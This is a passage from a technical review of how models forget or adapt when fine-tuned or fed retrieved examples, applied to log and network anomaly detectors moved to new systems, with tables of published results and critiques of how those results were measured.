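However, the comparison may make the schedule look better than it is. The researchers chose the standard runs only for their score on the new task, and the small fixed steps because they kept average forgetting below 2 points. A learning rate between the two might have balanced new-task performance and forgetting better than either.

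Other measures improved less consistently. After training on the authors, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 2.6 points, compared with 13.9 for standard fine-tuning. Its stated confidence still became less accurate. The Brier score, which measures the average squared gap between confidence and correctness, rose by 9.1 points, compared with 14.7 for standard fine-tuning. On chemistry it rose by 2.6 points, more than the 1.4 for standard fine-tuning.

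### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on answers from an outside source. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting when both methods learn the new task equally well. They attribute this to reinforcement learning keeping the model's outputs closer to the original ones.

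In one test, a network sees a handwritten digit and, if the digit is even, may answer with any even number. Suppose that for one image the original network gives "4" a probability of 0.3, "8" a probability of 0.1, and odd numbers the remaining 0.6. Rewarding correct answers raises the probabilities of "4" and "8" in proportion, to 0.75 and 0.25. A supervised dataset might instead label every such image "8", which trains the network to give "8" a probability of 1. The KL divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones is 0.92 nats in the first case and 2.30 in the second, although both networks are always right. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simple linear model how correct labels can cause forgetting by also teaching an arbitrary preference among correct answers.

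The KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit network and 71% in language models. Changes in the digit network's weights predicted forgetting less well, accounting for 58% of the variation when weighted by importance, as in EWC, and 34% when simply added up. Shenfeld and colleagues also constructed the set of correct labels closest to the original network's outputs. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that the choice of answers matters more than the algorithm.

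In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on larger models. The answers used for supervised training came from a 70-billion-parameter model. Each cell gives the gain on the new task and the average loss on other tasks, both in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Model, new task | Supervised: gain, loss | Reinforcement: gain, loss |
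|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, following instructions | 25.2, 27.8 | 18.4, 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 11.1, 38.5 | 14.6, −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 25.5, 36.4 | 60.4, −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, following instructions | 24.2, 5.6 | 17.0, 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general knowledge | 9.4, 14.6 | 8.4, 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic | 10.4, 29.2 | 29.2, −0.3 |

Instruction following was the only task on which reinforcement learning taught the models clearly less than supervised training did. The two methods' gains were closest for Qwen on general knowledge, where reinforcement learning caused a loss of 0.2 points from forgetting, compared with 14.6 for supervised training. Removing the usual penalty for departing from the original model made little difference, except for Llama models on instruction following. The protection came from training the model on its own current answers. Supervised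 training gained much of the same protection when the model generated new answers before each pass through the data and trained on the correct ones. Using only the original model's answers was not enough to achieve this.

The KL explanation only partly fits these results. Across all of Chen and colleagues' models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that a larger divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less forgetting on another, although each comparison had only six data points.

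Luo and colleagues suggest this is likely because the divergence on new inputs shows how the old behaviour has changed only if the old and new inputs are similar. They trained models that handle images and text on five recent tasks, including navigation and reading financial charts, and found that reinforcement learning also caused catastrophic forgetting. They suspect that earlier studies reported less forgetting partly because the models had already been trained on similar tasks.

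Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, identified the attention heads (small units that pass information between positions in a sequence) that Qwen2.5-3B relies on to answer science questions. After supervised training, the model still relied on 52% of the original heads, compared with 68% after reinforcement learning. It also forgot less after reinforcement learning, even though its outputs had moved further from the original ones.

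This doesn't directly contradict Shenfeld and colleagues, because they measured divergence on the new task and Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured it on the old ones. The overlap figures also need to be compared with chance. The supervised model's set contained 46% of all the heads in the network, so a random set of that size would include about 46% of the original heads. For reinforcement learning, the chance figure is 51%. The supervised result is therefore barely above chance, and searching the unchanged model twice would have shown how much the search results vary on their own. The reinforcement learning also started from the supervised model, so the experiment tested the effect of adding a second stage rather than two separate methods.

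The model trained with reinforcement learning forgot less, but it learned the science task more slowly than the supervised model. The slowdown could be much greater for a log detector. If the file model gives fetch a probability of 0.01 after an open, it would produce fetch only about once in 100 attempts, and only that attempt would earn a reward. With supervised training, the model learns from the correct event every time it appears in the log. Reinforcement learning is better suited to tasks where a model writes whole answers, many different answers are acceptable, and some of the model's answers are already right.

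## Adapting from examples at prediction time without changing weights

The engineers can also leave the file model's weights alone and supply part of the second computer's log with each query. Language models work this way when a prompt contains worked examples, which researchers call in-context learning. The model can't forget anything because its weights don't change, and removing the examples restores its old predictions exactly. But every prediction depends on which examples the engineers supply.

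### A store of contexts and next words

Khandelwal, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation*, used a simple form of this idea. They ran a finished translation model once over translated text from a new subject, such as law. At each position they saved the model's context vector and the word that came next. To translate a new sentence, the model computes its current context vector, finds the 64 closest saved vectors, and lets their next words vote:

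p_store(y) ∝ Σ exp(−d_i / T), with the sum running over the retrieved contexts i whose next word was y.

Here d_i is the squared distance to a saved vector, and a higher temperature T spreads the vote more evenly. The final prediction blends the vote with the model's own probability:

p(y) = λ p_store(y) + (1 − λ) p_model(y)

Suppose a version of the file model with a longer memory has just read an open on the second computer. It retrieves three contexts, two followed by fetch (at distances 0 and 5) and one followed by read (at distance 10). With T = 10, their weights are 1, 0.607 and 0.368, so the vote gives fetch 0.81 and read 0.19. With λ = 0.7, fetch gets 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.57 and read gets 0.7 × 0.19 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.34. The vote doesn't need an output embedding for fetch, because the store holds the event's name.

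The read in the store came from a program that skipped the fetch, which is a fault on this computer. Deleting that entry would lower the probability of read only to 0.21, all of it from the original model. Because read would still rank second, a detector with k = 2 would keep missing the fault at any λ below 1.

Khandelwal and colleagues tested a German-to-English model trained mainly on news. The table gives BLEU scores.

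| Subject | Words in its store | No store | Subject's own store | News store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 5.7 million | 39.9 | 54.4 | 40.2 |
| Law | 18.3 million | 45.7 | 61.8 | 46.7 |
| Computing | 3.1 million | 38.0 | 45.8 | 40.3 |
| Koran | 0.45 million | 16.3 | 19.5 | 18.0 |
| Subtitles | 159 million | 29.2 | 31.7 | 29.2 |

The average gain was 8.8 points with a store of examples from the same subject and 1.1 with a store of 770 million words of news, so most of the benefit came from having relevant examples. A single store combining all the subjects and the news gave an average gain of 9.2 points. Its irrelevant examples did little harm because the search seldom retrieved them.

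The subject stores averaged 42.6, compared with 40.3 for models that other researchers had trained separately on each subject. The starting models differed, so this doesn't show that retrieval beats fine-tuning. On subtitles, Khandelwal and colleagues' model scored 29.2 without any adaptation, while the model trained on subtitles scored 27.3.

Searching a store of billions of words made translation about 100 times slower. Smaller stores are faster and keep much of the gain. The method also relies on context vectors from a model that never trained on the new subject, and *Bridging the Domain Gaps in Context Representations* (2023) found that this makes the search less accurate. The original file model sees only the last event, so no store could help distinguish one open event from another.

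### Predicting events in an unfamiliar system

A translation model's vectors were never meant for searching. Spaeh, Jaffe and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models for Event Prediction Across Heterogeneous Event Logs*, instead trained a network to make predictions from a store. Their Foundation Event Predictor (FEP) has to work on systems whose event labels have nothing in common, since event 7 might be a purchase order in one log and a blood test in another. It works as follows:

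1. The engineers supply a context set of up to 2,048 sequences from the new system.
2. FEP gives each event type a vector. During training, it reshuffles the vectors among the event types or draws new random ones in every episode, so no label keeps a fixed meaning.
3. A transformer turns the history up to each point in the context set into a key vector k_i, and FEP encodes the event that came next as a value vector v_i.
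4. The same transformer turns the current history into a query vector q. Each stored history gets a weight a_i = exp(q · k_i / √D) / Σ exp(q · k_j / √D), where D is the length of the vectors.
5. A small output network turns the weighted sum Σ a_i v_i into a score for each event type and a predicted waiting time.

This resembles the vote in translation, except that every stored history contributes and the network has learned which histories count as similar. If the context set comes from the second computer, fetch is an ordinary label and an open straight after a read is an ordinary pattern, so FEP could handle both the new event and the missing close event.

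Spaeh and colleagues trained FEP on 696 real datasets and tested it on 50 others, including 12 from environmental monitoring, a field absent from the training data. They drew the context from older sequences and tested on the newest 15%. The table shows the share of next events predicted correctly, grouping the datasets by how hard they were for two conventional models.

| Model | Training on the target system | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
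|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Full | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| FEP's design, without the 696 datasets | Full | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| FEP | None | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| FM-v2 | None | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| FIM-PP | None | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| FIM-PP | Fine-tuning | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.32 |

FM-v2 retrieves the 20 most similar histories for each prediction. *In-Context Learning of Temporal Point Processes with Foundation Inference Models* (2025) describes FIM-PP, a model pretrained only on synthetic sequences, and reports that fine-tuning improves it within a few iterations. Fine-tuning also helped FIM-PP a lot here, but it still performed worse than FEP. The comparison is uneven, because fine-tuning used at most 500 sequences, while FEP had up to 2,048 in its context set. Spaeh and colleagues did not fine-tune FEP, so we don't know whether doing so would close its gap of 1 to 3 points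 to the transformer.

In a smaller test, training on more varied data raised accuracy from 39.1% with 3 datasets to 67.5% with 30, but using all 696 raised it only to 68.7%. Accuracy fell from 68.0% to 64.1% when labels kept the same vectors throughout training.

FEP also takes little compute to run. With 2,048 context sequences of 100 events each, it processed a new 100-event sequence in 2.6 milliseconds on one graphics processor, using 0.56 GiB of memory. With 16,384 context sequences, it took 10.7 milliseconds and used 4.2 GiB. These times exclude encoding the context set, which FEP does once before reusing the result.

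None of these tests measured fault detection. In datasets with more than 100 event types, Spaeh and colleagues merged all but the 99 most common into a single "other" type, so a log detector built this way could not distinguish rare messages from one another.

### A codebook learned from synthetic sequences

Math, Forstenhäusler and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *DES-JEPA*, replace event names with a shared codebook of 768 learned codes. They trained only on synthetic sequences from six families of random processes, including chains like the file model's table, bursts of repeated events and short fixed routines. The sequences had between 3 and 1,024 event types.

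Two networks share the work. The first, DES-JEPA, learns the codes:

1. It describes each event by 14 statistics, such as how often that type has occurred and how long ago it last did. The event's name plays no part.
2. A "teacher" network turns the next two events into a vector and picks the nearest code.
3. A "student" network learns to predict that code from the history alone. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's.

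The second network, DES-PFN, receives 128 sequences from the new system along with the current history, all translated into codes, and predicts the next code. To turn that code back into an event, the method weights each event in the context by how similar its code is to the predicted one, then adds up the weights for each type of event. If two fetches have weights of 0.9 and 0.6 and one read has 0.5, fetch gets 1.5 / 2.0 = 0.75 of the total weight.

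DES-PFN can therefore predict event types that never occurred in its training, but only if they occur in the context. For example, it cannot predict fetch if none of the 128 context sequences contains it.

The table gives next-event accuracy. The fifth column shows the best result from three conventional models trained from scratch on the same 128 sequences, and the last column shows the best result from the same three models trained on all available data.

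| Data | Event types | DES-PFN | FIM-PP | Trained on the same 128 | Trained on all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retweets | 3 | 0.520 | 0.462 | 0.531 | 0.591 |
| Stack Overflow badges | 22 | 0.356 | 0.441 | 0.413 | 0.420 |
| Taobao shopping | 17 | 0.420 | 0.516 | 0.490 | 0.559 |
| Amazon reviews | 16 | 0.241 | 0.207 | 0.193 | 0.319 |
| HDFS | 14 | 0.200 | 0.266 | – | 0.103 |
| Blue Gene/L | 120 | 0.136 | – | – | 0.063 |
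| MIMIC-IV laboratory tests | 441 | 0.029 | – | – | 0.004 |
| Vehicle faults | 500 | 0.162 | – | – | – |

FIM-PP beat DES-PFN on three of the five datasets that both could handle, although Math and colleagues call DES-PFN the best-performing model for event sequences. Ordinary training on the same 128 sequences also beat DES-PFN on three of the four datasets where they tried it, but the difference on retweets is within the margin of error.

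DES-PFN's clearest advantage is that it can run with hundreds of event types, while FIM-PP supports at most 22. DES-PFN's lead over the trained models on the two system logs means little. Guessing at random among the 14 HDFS event types would be right 7% of the time, so a trained model with 10% accuracy has learned almost nothing. DES-PFN's 20% is better, but far below the 88.9% that DeepLog reached in a different set-up.

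The codes are part of the problem because many events have similar statistics and therefore share a code. Fetch and read could easily share one if each occurs once per file. On synthetic sequences with up to 300 event types, decoding the correct code recovered the right event only 2.5 to 12.7% of the time.

### Comparing a message with known normal ones

A log detector can use stored examples without predicting the next event. *RAPID* (No et al., 2023) stores one copy of each distinct normal message and uses BERT, without further training, to compute a vector for the whole message and one for each word piece. When a new message arrives, RAPID uses the whole-message vectors to narrow the store to a shortlist. It then matches each word piece in the new message to the most similar piece in a shortlisted message and adds up the similarities. The anomaly score is the distance to the closest stored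 message. Remapping also finds the nearest known message but discards the distance to it.

RAPID's F1 score was 0.9999 on Blue Gene/L, 0.998 on Thunderbird and 0.924 on HDFS. All three are higher than a new user should expect, because the researchers followed earlier studies in choosing the alarm threshold that gave the best score on the test data. They also tested on all the anomalies but only a fifth of the normal messages, which raised the share of anomalies on Blue Gene/L from 7% to 28%.

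Thunderbird is a better test of the method than Blue Gene/L, where checking only for new templates is nearly enough. With a thousandth of the normal messages in its store, RAPID still reached an F1 of 0.969 on Thunderbird. F1 was 0.788 when it compared only whole-message vectors, so matching individual word pieces helps when few examples are available. RAPID was also fast enough for Thunderbird, checking about 3,000 messages a second, while the machine produced about 8.

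The main danger is that a faulty message gets into the store. Because only the nearest message counts, every later copy of the faulty one would match it perfectly and pass as normal. Averaging over several neighbours would dilute this error, but it can also bring in unrelated messages, which is why averaging over ten neighbours lowered F1 on Blue Gene/L to 0.513. On HDFS, where each item is a whole group of messages, the same average raised F1 to 0.970.

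RAPID also evaluates each message separately on the supercomputer logs. It would stop flagging fetches as soon as the store contained one, but it could not detect that a program had skipped the fetch.

### Choosing examples for a language model

The most similar example is not always the most useful. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LogICL*, measure usefulness directly. They ask a language model, Qwen3-14B, for the probability that a log sequence is anomalous, first with no example (p₀) and then with one labelled example (p₁). If y is 1 for an anomaly and 0 otherwise, the example's usefulness is

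δ = |p₀ − y| − |p₁ − y|

If an example raises the probability for a real anomaly from 0.3 to 0.9, δ is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. In one case, Thunderbird messages about a network running out of addresses gave a δ above 0.8 for Blue Gene/L messages about crashing programs, although the two texts had a cosine similarity below 0.1. Both are bursts of repeated messages about something becoming unavailable.

Ye and colleagues use these scores to train a small text encoder, leaving the language model's weights unchanged. For a new sequence, the encoder finds similar sequences in the pool, and the system adds the examples that helped most with those.

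The pool held 50,000 labelled sequences from a source system and the first 5,000 from the target. The table gives F1 scores with eight examples per query. The second column shows the F1 score a detector would get by flagging every sequence.

| Source → target | Flag everything | Random examples | Most similar examples | LogICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty → Blue Gene/L | 35.2 | 35.2 | 30.3 | 74.0 |
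| Blue Gene/L → Thunderbird | 47.5 | 47.5 | 39.0 | 89.3 |
| Blue Gene/L → Liberty | 81.2 | 81.2 | 11.1 | 79.6 |
| Thunderbird → Liberty | 81.2 | 79.5 | 67.5 | 85.2 |

With random examples, the language model flagged essentially every sequence as anomalous in the first three rows. LogICL did far better in the first two. On Liberty, where 68% of the test sequences are anomalous, it scored slightly worse than flagging everything in one row and 4 points better in the other. MetaLog, which adapts by changing its weights, scored lower than LogICL in all four rows, though by only 0.1 points in the last.

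The score of 11.1 shows that an unrepresentative pool can hurt anomaly detection. All 5,000 Liberty sequences in the pool were normal. They were probably also the closest matches for new Liberty sequences, so the language model would have received eight examples labelled normal. It missed 93% of the anomalies. A team with a new system has the same problem if it collects examples before the first fault.

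Ye and colleagues also tried example pools with no target sequences. On Blue Gene/L, LogICL's F1 was 37.3, while LogPrompt, which gives a language model instructions but no examples, scored 52.2. The two methods' prompts also differ, so the examples may not explain the whole gap. On HDFS, LogICL scored 34.7 and missed 77% of the anomalies. Adding more examples didn't reliably help. When Blue Gene/L was the source and Liberty the target, recall fell when more than six examples were used.

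LogICL takes a lot of computation both to prepare and to run. Preparing it for one pair of systems takes about 6.5 million calls to the language model, because it scores 128 candidate examples for each of 50,583 distinct sequences. Each new sequence then needs another call, with eight examples in the prompt.

### When a longer context hurts

Examples can also be accurate but out of date. Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, in *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, studied the case where the examples follow one relation between input and output and the query follows another. In the simplest version, the examples follow y = x and the query follows y = κx. For an input of 1, the model predicts 0 with no examples, so its squared error is κ². With many examples, it predicts 1, and the error is (1 − κ)².

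| κ | Error with no examples | Error with many examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.49 |

More examples help only if κ is above 0.5. With many inputs, each relation is a vector of coefficients, and the condition becomes κ cos θ > 1/2, where κ is the length of the new vector divided by that of the old one and θ is the angle between them. Nguyen and colleagues proved this for a form of linear regression in which all the inputs vary equally. They also trained a transformer on about a million linear relations with 32 inputs each and gave it up to about 48 examples at a time. Its errors closely followed the theory, including where they rose with more examples because the relation had changed a lot.

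If the change affects only inputs that vary little, adding examples can first lower the error and then raise it, so a moderate number works best. The model learns the stronger, unchanged relations from the first examples and the weaker, outdated ones only from later examples.

The threshold of one half doesn't carry over to log events, because it depends on squared error and on a model that predicts 0 by default. But examples still help if the pattern in them is closer to the current one than the model's own prediction would be.

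Suppose a software update on the second computer removes the close after each read. If the store holds 90 reads from before the update, each followed by a close, and 10 from after it, each followed by an open, a vote among all of them gives open a probability of only 0.10. Adding more of the old log lowers that probability further. If the histories before and after the update look the same, no similarity measure can separate them. The engineers can delete everything recorded before the update, which takes effect at once without retraining, but they have to know when the change happened.

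## Measured reliability after software and network changes

Before relying on any of these methods, the engineers need to estimate how well their detector will work after the move. Published scores are often a poor guide. Xiao and colleagues tested six detectors on the Blue Gene/L log. All six had an average precision above 0.9 when trained on a random 70% of the log and tested on the rest, but the best scored 0.676 when they were trained on the first 70% and tested on the last 30%.

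### Random splits and splits by time

Each test item was a window of 100 lines, which counted as anomalous if it contained at least one alert. About 10% of windows were anomalous, so a random ranking would score about 0.10.

| Detector | What it reads | Random split | Split by time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Event counts | 0.987 | 0.277 |
| Random forest | Event counts | 0.998 | 0.388 |
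| XGBoost | Event counts | 0.998 | 0.448 |
| LSTM | Order of templates | 0.946 | 0.236 |
| Logistic regression | Template text | 0.916 | 0.205 |
| XGBoost | Template text | 0.992 | 0.676 |

The LSTM, the type of recurrent network DeepLog uses, was trained here on labelled windows rather than to predict the next event. Its score of 0.236 is the average of five runs with a standard deviation of 0.151, so a run slightly below average would do no better than a random ranking.

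The random split makes the test easy because the logs are repetitive. Exactly 88.4% of the Blue Gene/L test windows and 99.95% of the HDFS test sessions had the same event counts as some training item. A detector could classify nearly all of these by looking up the matching item's label. Only about 86 of the roughly 172,500 HDFS test sessions had new counts, so a score of 0.999 on that test is almost no evidence of how a detector handles new patterns.

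Xiao and colleagues also split HDFS without changing the period, putting all sessions with the same event counts on the same side so that no test session repeated the counts of a training session. The LSTM's average precision fell from 0.999 to 0.627. Logistic regression on event counts, one of the weaker detectors in the random test, scored highest at 0.867. Results varied widely between splits because some patterns are so common that moving one greatly changes the test set, whose anomaly rate ranged from 2.5% to 7.0%.

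This second test is harsher than normal operation, where the same common patterns keep recurring. If the system does not change, the random split may estimate average performance fairly well, but it is not a valid forecast of performance after a change.

### Why the time-based score has several causes

It is tempting to blame the new templates for the whole drop on Blue Gene/L, since 1,222 of the 2,746 templates first appeared in the test period. But the later period also had different faults and different combinations of familiar events. The random split gave the text-based detectors another advantage, because their word vectors came from the templates of the whole log. In the time-based test, the vectors came only from the 1,524 templates known at the cutoff. (The anomaly rate was about the same in both tests, so it doesn't explain the drop.)

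When Xiao and colleagues rebuilt the word vectors with the later templates included, but without any later labels, text-based XGBoost's score rose from 0.676 to 0.796. This closed a little over a third of the gap to its random-split score of 0.992. The gain is only a rough measure of how much the missing vocabulary matters, because rebuilding also changed the vectors of the old templates.

Changing the settings of the program that turns log messages into templates had an effect of similar size. Under four settings, the same detector scored between 0.617 and 0.741. A lead of 0.1 for one detector over another could therefore come from differences in how the teams prepared their logs.

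Moving the cutoff also changes the result. In these tests, each detector was trained on all of the log before the cutoff and scored on the next tenth of the log.

| Cutoff | Anomaly rate in test | LSTM | XGBoost, counts | XGBoost, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3% | 0.475 | 0.902 | 0.838 |
| 60% | 10.8% | 0.201 | 0.376 | 0.663 |
| 70% | 13.2% | 0.373 | 0.588 | 0.760 |
| 80% | 5.9% | 0.273 | 0.332 | 0.776 |

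More training data did not reliably help. All three detectors did best in the first row, where they had the least data and a random ranking would have scored only 0.013. The amount of history, the kinds of fault, the anomaly rate and the number of new templates all differ between rows, so the table can't separate their effects. It does show that a score from one cutoff may not be typical of scores from other cutoffs on the same log.

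### From one system to another

Moving a detector between systems is harder still. The LSTM and the count-based detectors cannot work on the new system without some mapping, because the two systems' template numbers are unrelated. Xiao and colleagues therefore used XGBoost with template text. They varied whether the word vectors and word weights came from the source system alone or also used unlabelled templates from the target.

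| Word vectors from | Word weights from | HDFS to Blue Gene/L | Blue Gene/L to HDFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Source | 0.191 | 0.089 |
| Source | Target | 0.187 | 0.132 |
| Both | Source | 0.297 | 0.039 |
| Both | Target | 0.325 | 0.142 |
| Random ranking | | 0.10 | 0.03 |

HDFS has only 29 templates with a small vocabulary. With source information alone, 91.7% of the Blue Gene/L templates contained no known word and received a zero vector. Two thirds of the windows consisted entirely of such templates, so the detector could not tell those windows apart. Adding the target's templates gave the missing words vectors, although the detector still had no examples of Blue Gene/L faults.

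The improvement from 0.191 to 0.325 is uncertain because the standard deviations over five runs were 0.107 and 0.159. Even with the better score, the detector would be of little use to an operator. An operator who reviewed the 5% of windows it ranked highest would find 15.7% of the anomalies, and about two-thirds of those windows would be normal.

### Catching faults with new templates

*FAME* reports a far better result on the same log. Its detector trained on the first 85% of Blue Gene/L and classified each line in the last 15%. Of the 46,278 anomalous lines in the test, 36,936 had templates that were absent from the training period, and the detector caught 97.7% of these. It works as follows:

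1. People label up to 100 lines for each template in the training period, 53,287 lines in all.
2. A language model sorts the templates into failure domains, such as memory errors or network faults. In some domains, every labelled line is a fault.
3. Two small text classifiers read each new line. One decides whether it belongs to any failure domain, and the other picks the domain.
4. If the domain contains only faults, the line raises an alarm. Otherwise, a classifier trained for that domain decides.

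A fallback classifier checks the lines that fit no domain. None of the classifiers uses template numbers, so a new message about a memory error can reach the right domain because it shares words with older messages. Such similarity makes remapping dangerous, but it is useful here because the detector already has labelled faults that resemble the new message.

Two simpler detectors, trained on the same labels, help explain the result. A random forest given only template numbers caught 20.19% of the anomalies, exactly the share whose templates were already known, so it evidently caught all of those and no others. Logistic regression on text vectors caught 96.1% of all anomalies, so it must have caught at least 95% of those with new templates. But only half of its alarms were real, compared with 98.2% for the full system. Text vectors and labelled faults were therefore enough to find almost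 all the new faults, and the failure domains mainly reduced false alarms.

The 97.7% is also a share of lines, not of fault types, so a few long incidents may account for most of the 36,936 lines. The overall results are the best of five runs, and they depend on which language model sorted the templates. The F1 score ranged from 92.6% to 98.2% across four models.

It would be wrong to conclude that this detector is four times as good as the LSTM. The tests differ in nearly every respect:

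| | LSTM, Xiao and colleagues | *FAME* |
|---|---|---|
| Item to classify | Window of 100 lines | Single line |
| Input | Template numbers, with new ones as "unknown" | Message text |
| Training period | First 70% | First 85% |
| Labels | Every training window, about 33,000 | Up to 100 lines per template, 53,287 in all |
| Anomalies in test | 10.1% of windows | 6.5% of lines |
| Result | Average precision of 0.236 | Recall of 97.7% on anomalies with new templates |

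Recall alone can't be compared with average precision, since a detector that flagged every line would have 100% recall. The labels also differ, because one study labels individual lines while the other labels windows of 100 lines without identifying which line was the fault. Both studies nevertheless found that text helps with new templates. Measuring how much better one design is would require running both on the same lines with the same cutoff.

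### Software upgrades

Blue Gene/L changed gradually, but a software upgrade changes many log messages at once. To study this, *EvLog* (Huo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) collected logs from 22 workloads run on two versions each of Hadoop and Spark, which process data across many machines, with 18 types of injected fault.

Between Spark 2 and Spark 3, developers added, removed or reworded 24% of the logging statements. Most of these statements rarely run. The reworded statements made up 1.5% of the total but produced 8.75% of the messages. The percentages fit a total of 134 statements, which would mean developers reworded two.

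Those few edits cut DeepLog's F1 score from 0.905, when it trained and tested on Spark 2, to 0.032, when it moved to Spark 3. Recall hardly changed, going from 0.952 to 0.947, but precision fell to 0.017, or about 58 false alarms for every real one. A detector that flags every unfamiliar message would produce roughly this ratio, because about 8.8% of Spark 3 messages were new or reworded and only 0.15% were anomalous.

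EvLog, the detector Huo and colleagues propose, reads the message text and groups similar messages, so a reworded message usually joins the group of its older version. It then measures how far each message and its surroundings lie from normal ones. On Spark 3 its precision was 0.922, but its recall fell from 0.974 to 0.700. It also used a higher alarm threshold for the new version than for the old. Engineers with no labelled faults from the new version would have no obvious way to choose that threshold.

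Splitting the data by version does not remove repeated patterns either. In *LLM meets ML*, Hadadi, Xu and colleagues found that 84% of the Hadoop 3 sequences and 50% of the Spark 3 sequences also occurred in the training data from the older version. They removed these sequences from the test data and compared ten detectors, including their own, FlexLog, which combines the votes of a fine-tuned language model and two or three simpler classifiers. The table gives F1 scores from both studies.

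| Study and detector | Hadoop 2 → 2 | Hadoop 2 → 3 | Spark 2 → 2 | Spark 2 → 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huo and colleagues: DeepLog | 0.947 | 0.556 | 0.905 | 0.032 |
| Huo and colleagues: LogAnomaly | 0.958 | 0.560 | 0.935 | 0.038 |
| Huo and colleagues: EvLog | 0.963 | 0.847 | 0.972 | 0.795 |
| Hadadi and colleagues: DeepLog | 0.367 | 0.367 | 0.475 | 0.122 |
| Hadadi and colleagues: LightAD | 0.997 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.829 |
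| Hadadi and colleagues: FlexLog | 0.993 | 0.982 | 0.984 | 0.892 |

DeepLog scores 0.947 on an unchanged Hadoop 2 in one study and 0.367 in the other, although the logs are the same. Hadadi and colleagues removed the repeats and scored whole sequences instead of single messages. The gap between the two scores is larger than most of the drops the upgrades caused, so scores from the two halves of the table should not be ranked against each other.

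Much of the resilience of LightAD and FlexLog probably comes from training on labelled faults, whereas DeepLog, LogAnomaly and EvLog trained only on normal logs. LightAD just selects one of three simple classifiers, yet it lost less than 2 points on Hadoop.

Hadadi and colleagues emphasise that FlexLog needs about a third as many labelled sequences as the other detectors on these logs. Its training set included every distinct anomalous sequence and a fifth of the distinct normal ones. To build such a set, someone must already know which sequences are anomalous, so the saving in labelling work would be smaller. The saving is more convincing on a Linux server log, where the researchers drew 1,000 training sequences at random. FlexLog's F1 averaged 0.704 on a type of attack missing from its training data, while LightAD scored 0.677 with nearly five times as many training sequences.

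### New wording and new order

An upgrade changes both the messages and their order, so the scores above mix the two effects. Huo and colleagues separated them by editing the Spark 2 log. In one version they inserted, deleted or replaced a common word in some messages. In another they removed, repeated or shuffled a few messages in some sequences. EvLog's F1 was 0.42 with 30% of messages reworded and 0.86 with 30% of sequences altered.

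New wording therefore looks much more harmful than new order, but the two logs did not contain equal amounts of change. Rearranging a sequence affects only a few of its messages, so far less than 30% of the messages in the second log were out of place.

Hadadi and colleagues ran similar tests on whole sequences, rewording Spark logs and reordering HDFS logs. Each cell gives the F1 score before the edits and after editing 30% of the log.

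| Detector | New wording, Spark | New order, HDFS |
|---|---|---|
| FlexLog | 0.984 → 0.948 | 0.976 → 0.964 |
| LightAD | 0.968 → 0.923 | 0.983 → 0.940 |
| LogRobust | 0.952 → 0.938 | 0.969 → 0.646 |
| DeepLog | 0.475 → 0.160 | 0.814 → 0.682 |

Which kind of change does more harm depends on the detector. Rewording did little damage to the detectors trained with labelled faults, probably because a Spark sequence averages 67 messages and most of them kept their old wording. A detector that judges one message at a time can't draw on the unchanged messages around it. LogRobust represents templates by the meaning of their words, which protected it from new wording but not from new order.

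Small differences in the Spark column mean little. Almost all the recall figures are multiples of a fraction between 1/33 and 1/42, which implies that each test had only 33 to 42 anomalous sequences. Missing one more sequence would lower recall by 2 or 3 points.

The edits in both studies were also mild. The researchers chose changes that were unlikely to make a normal sequence faulty, so they mostly removed or moved unimportant messages. The missing close on the second computer is different, because on the first computer a missing close would have indicated a fault. Neither study tests whether a detector can learn that a missing event no longer indicates a fault.

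### Network traffic after a move

Intrusion detectors also become less reliable when they move to a new network with different users and services. Fu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *IDSMorph*, trained 16 existing detectors on one of 14 public datasets at a time and tested them on the others. Without tuning on the new network, their F1 scores fell by 55 points on average. After fine-tuning on a labeled 5% of the target data, the scores were still more than 34 points lower. With regular fine-tuning on each new stretch of traffic, the overall loss was 33 points.

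Their own system keeps its network weights fixed and uses unlabelled traffic to update what it treats as normal. It turns each connection into a vector, using the sizes, timing and direction of its packets. For each service, such as a search site, it finds the largest cluster of similar connections and flags any connection too far from that cluster's centre. It also compares the service with similar ones elsewhere and each user's device with the others. As traffic changes, the system moves the centres.

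With this method, the F1 score fell by at most 0.12 points after a move, according to the paper's abstract, or by at most 1 point, according to its detailed results. Removing the step that rebuilds the boundaries lowered the score by 21 points, more than removing any other part. This supports the idea that a detector can keep what it has learned about sequences in general and relearn only the boundaries of normal behavior.

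The comparison is still uneven because, in the test without tuning, the new system used unlabelled traffic from the new network and the older detectors received no data from it. Fu and colleagues could have reset the older detectors' thresholds on the same traffic, which would have shown how much of the new system's advantage comes from resetting the threshold and how much from better vectors.

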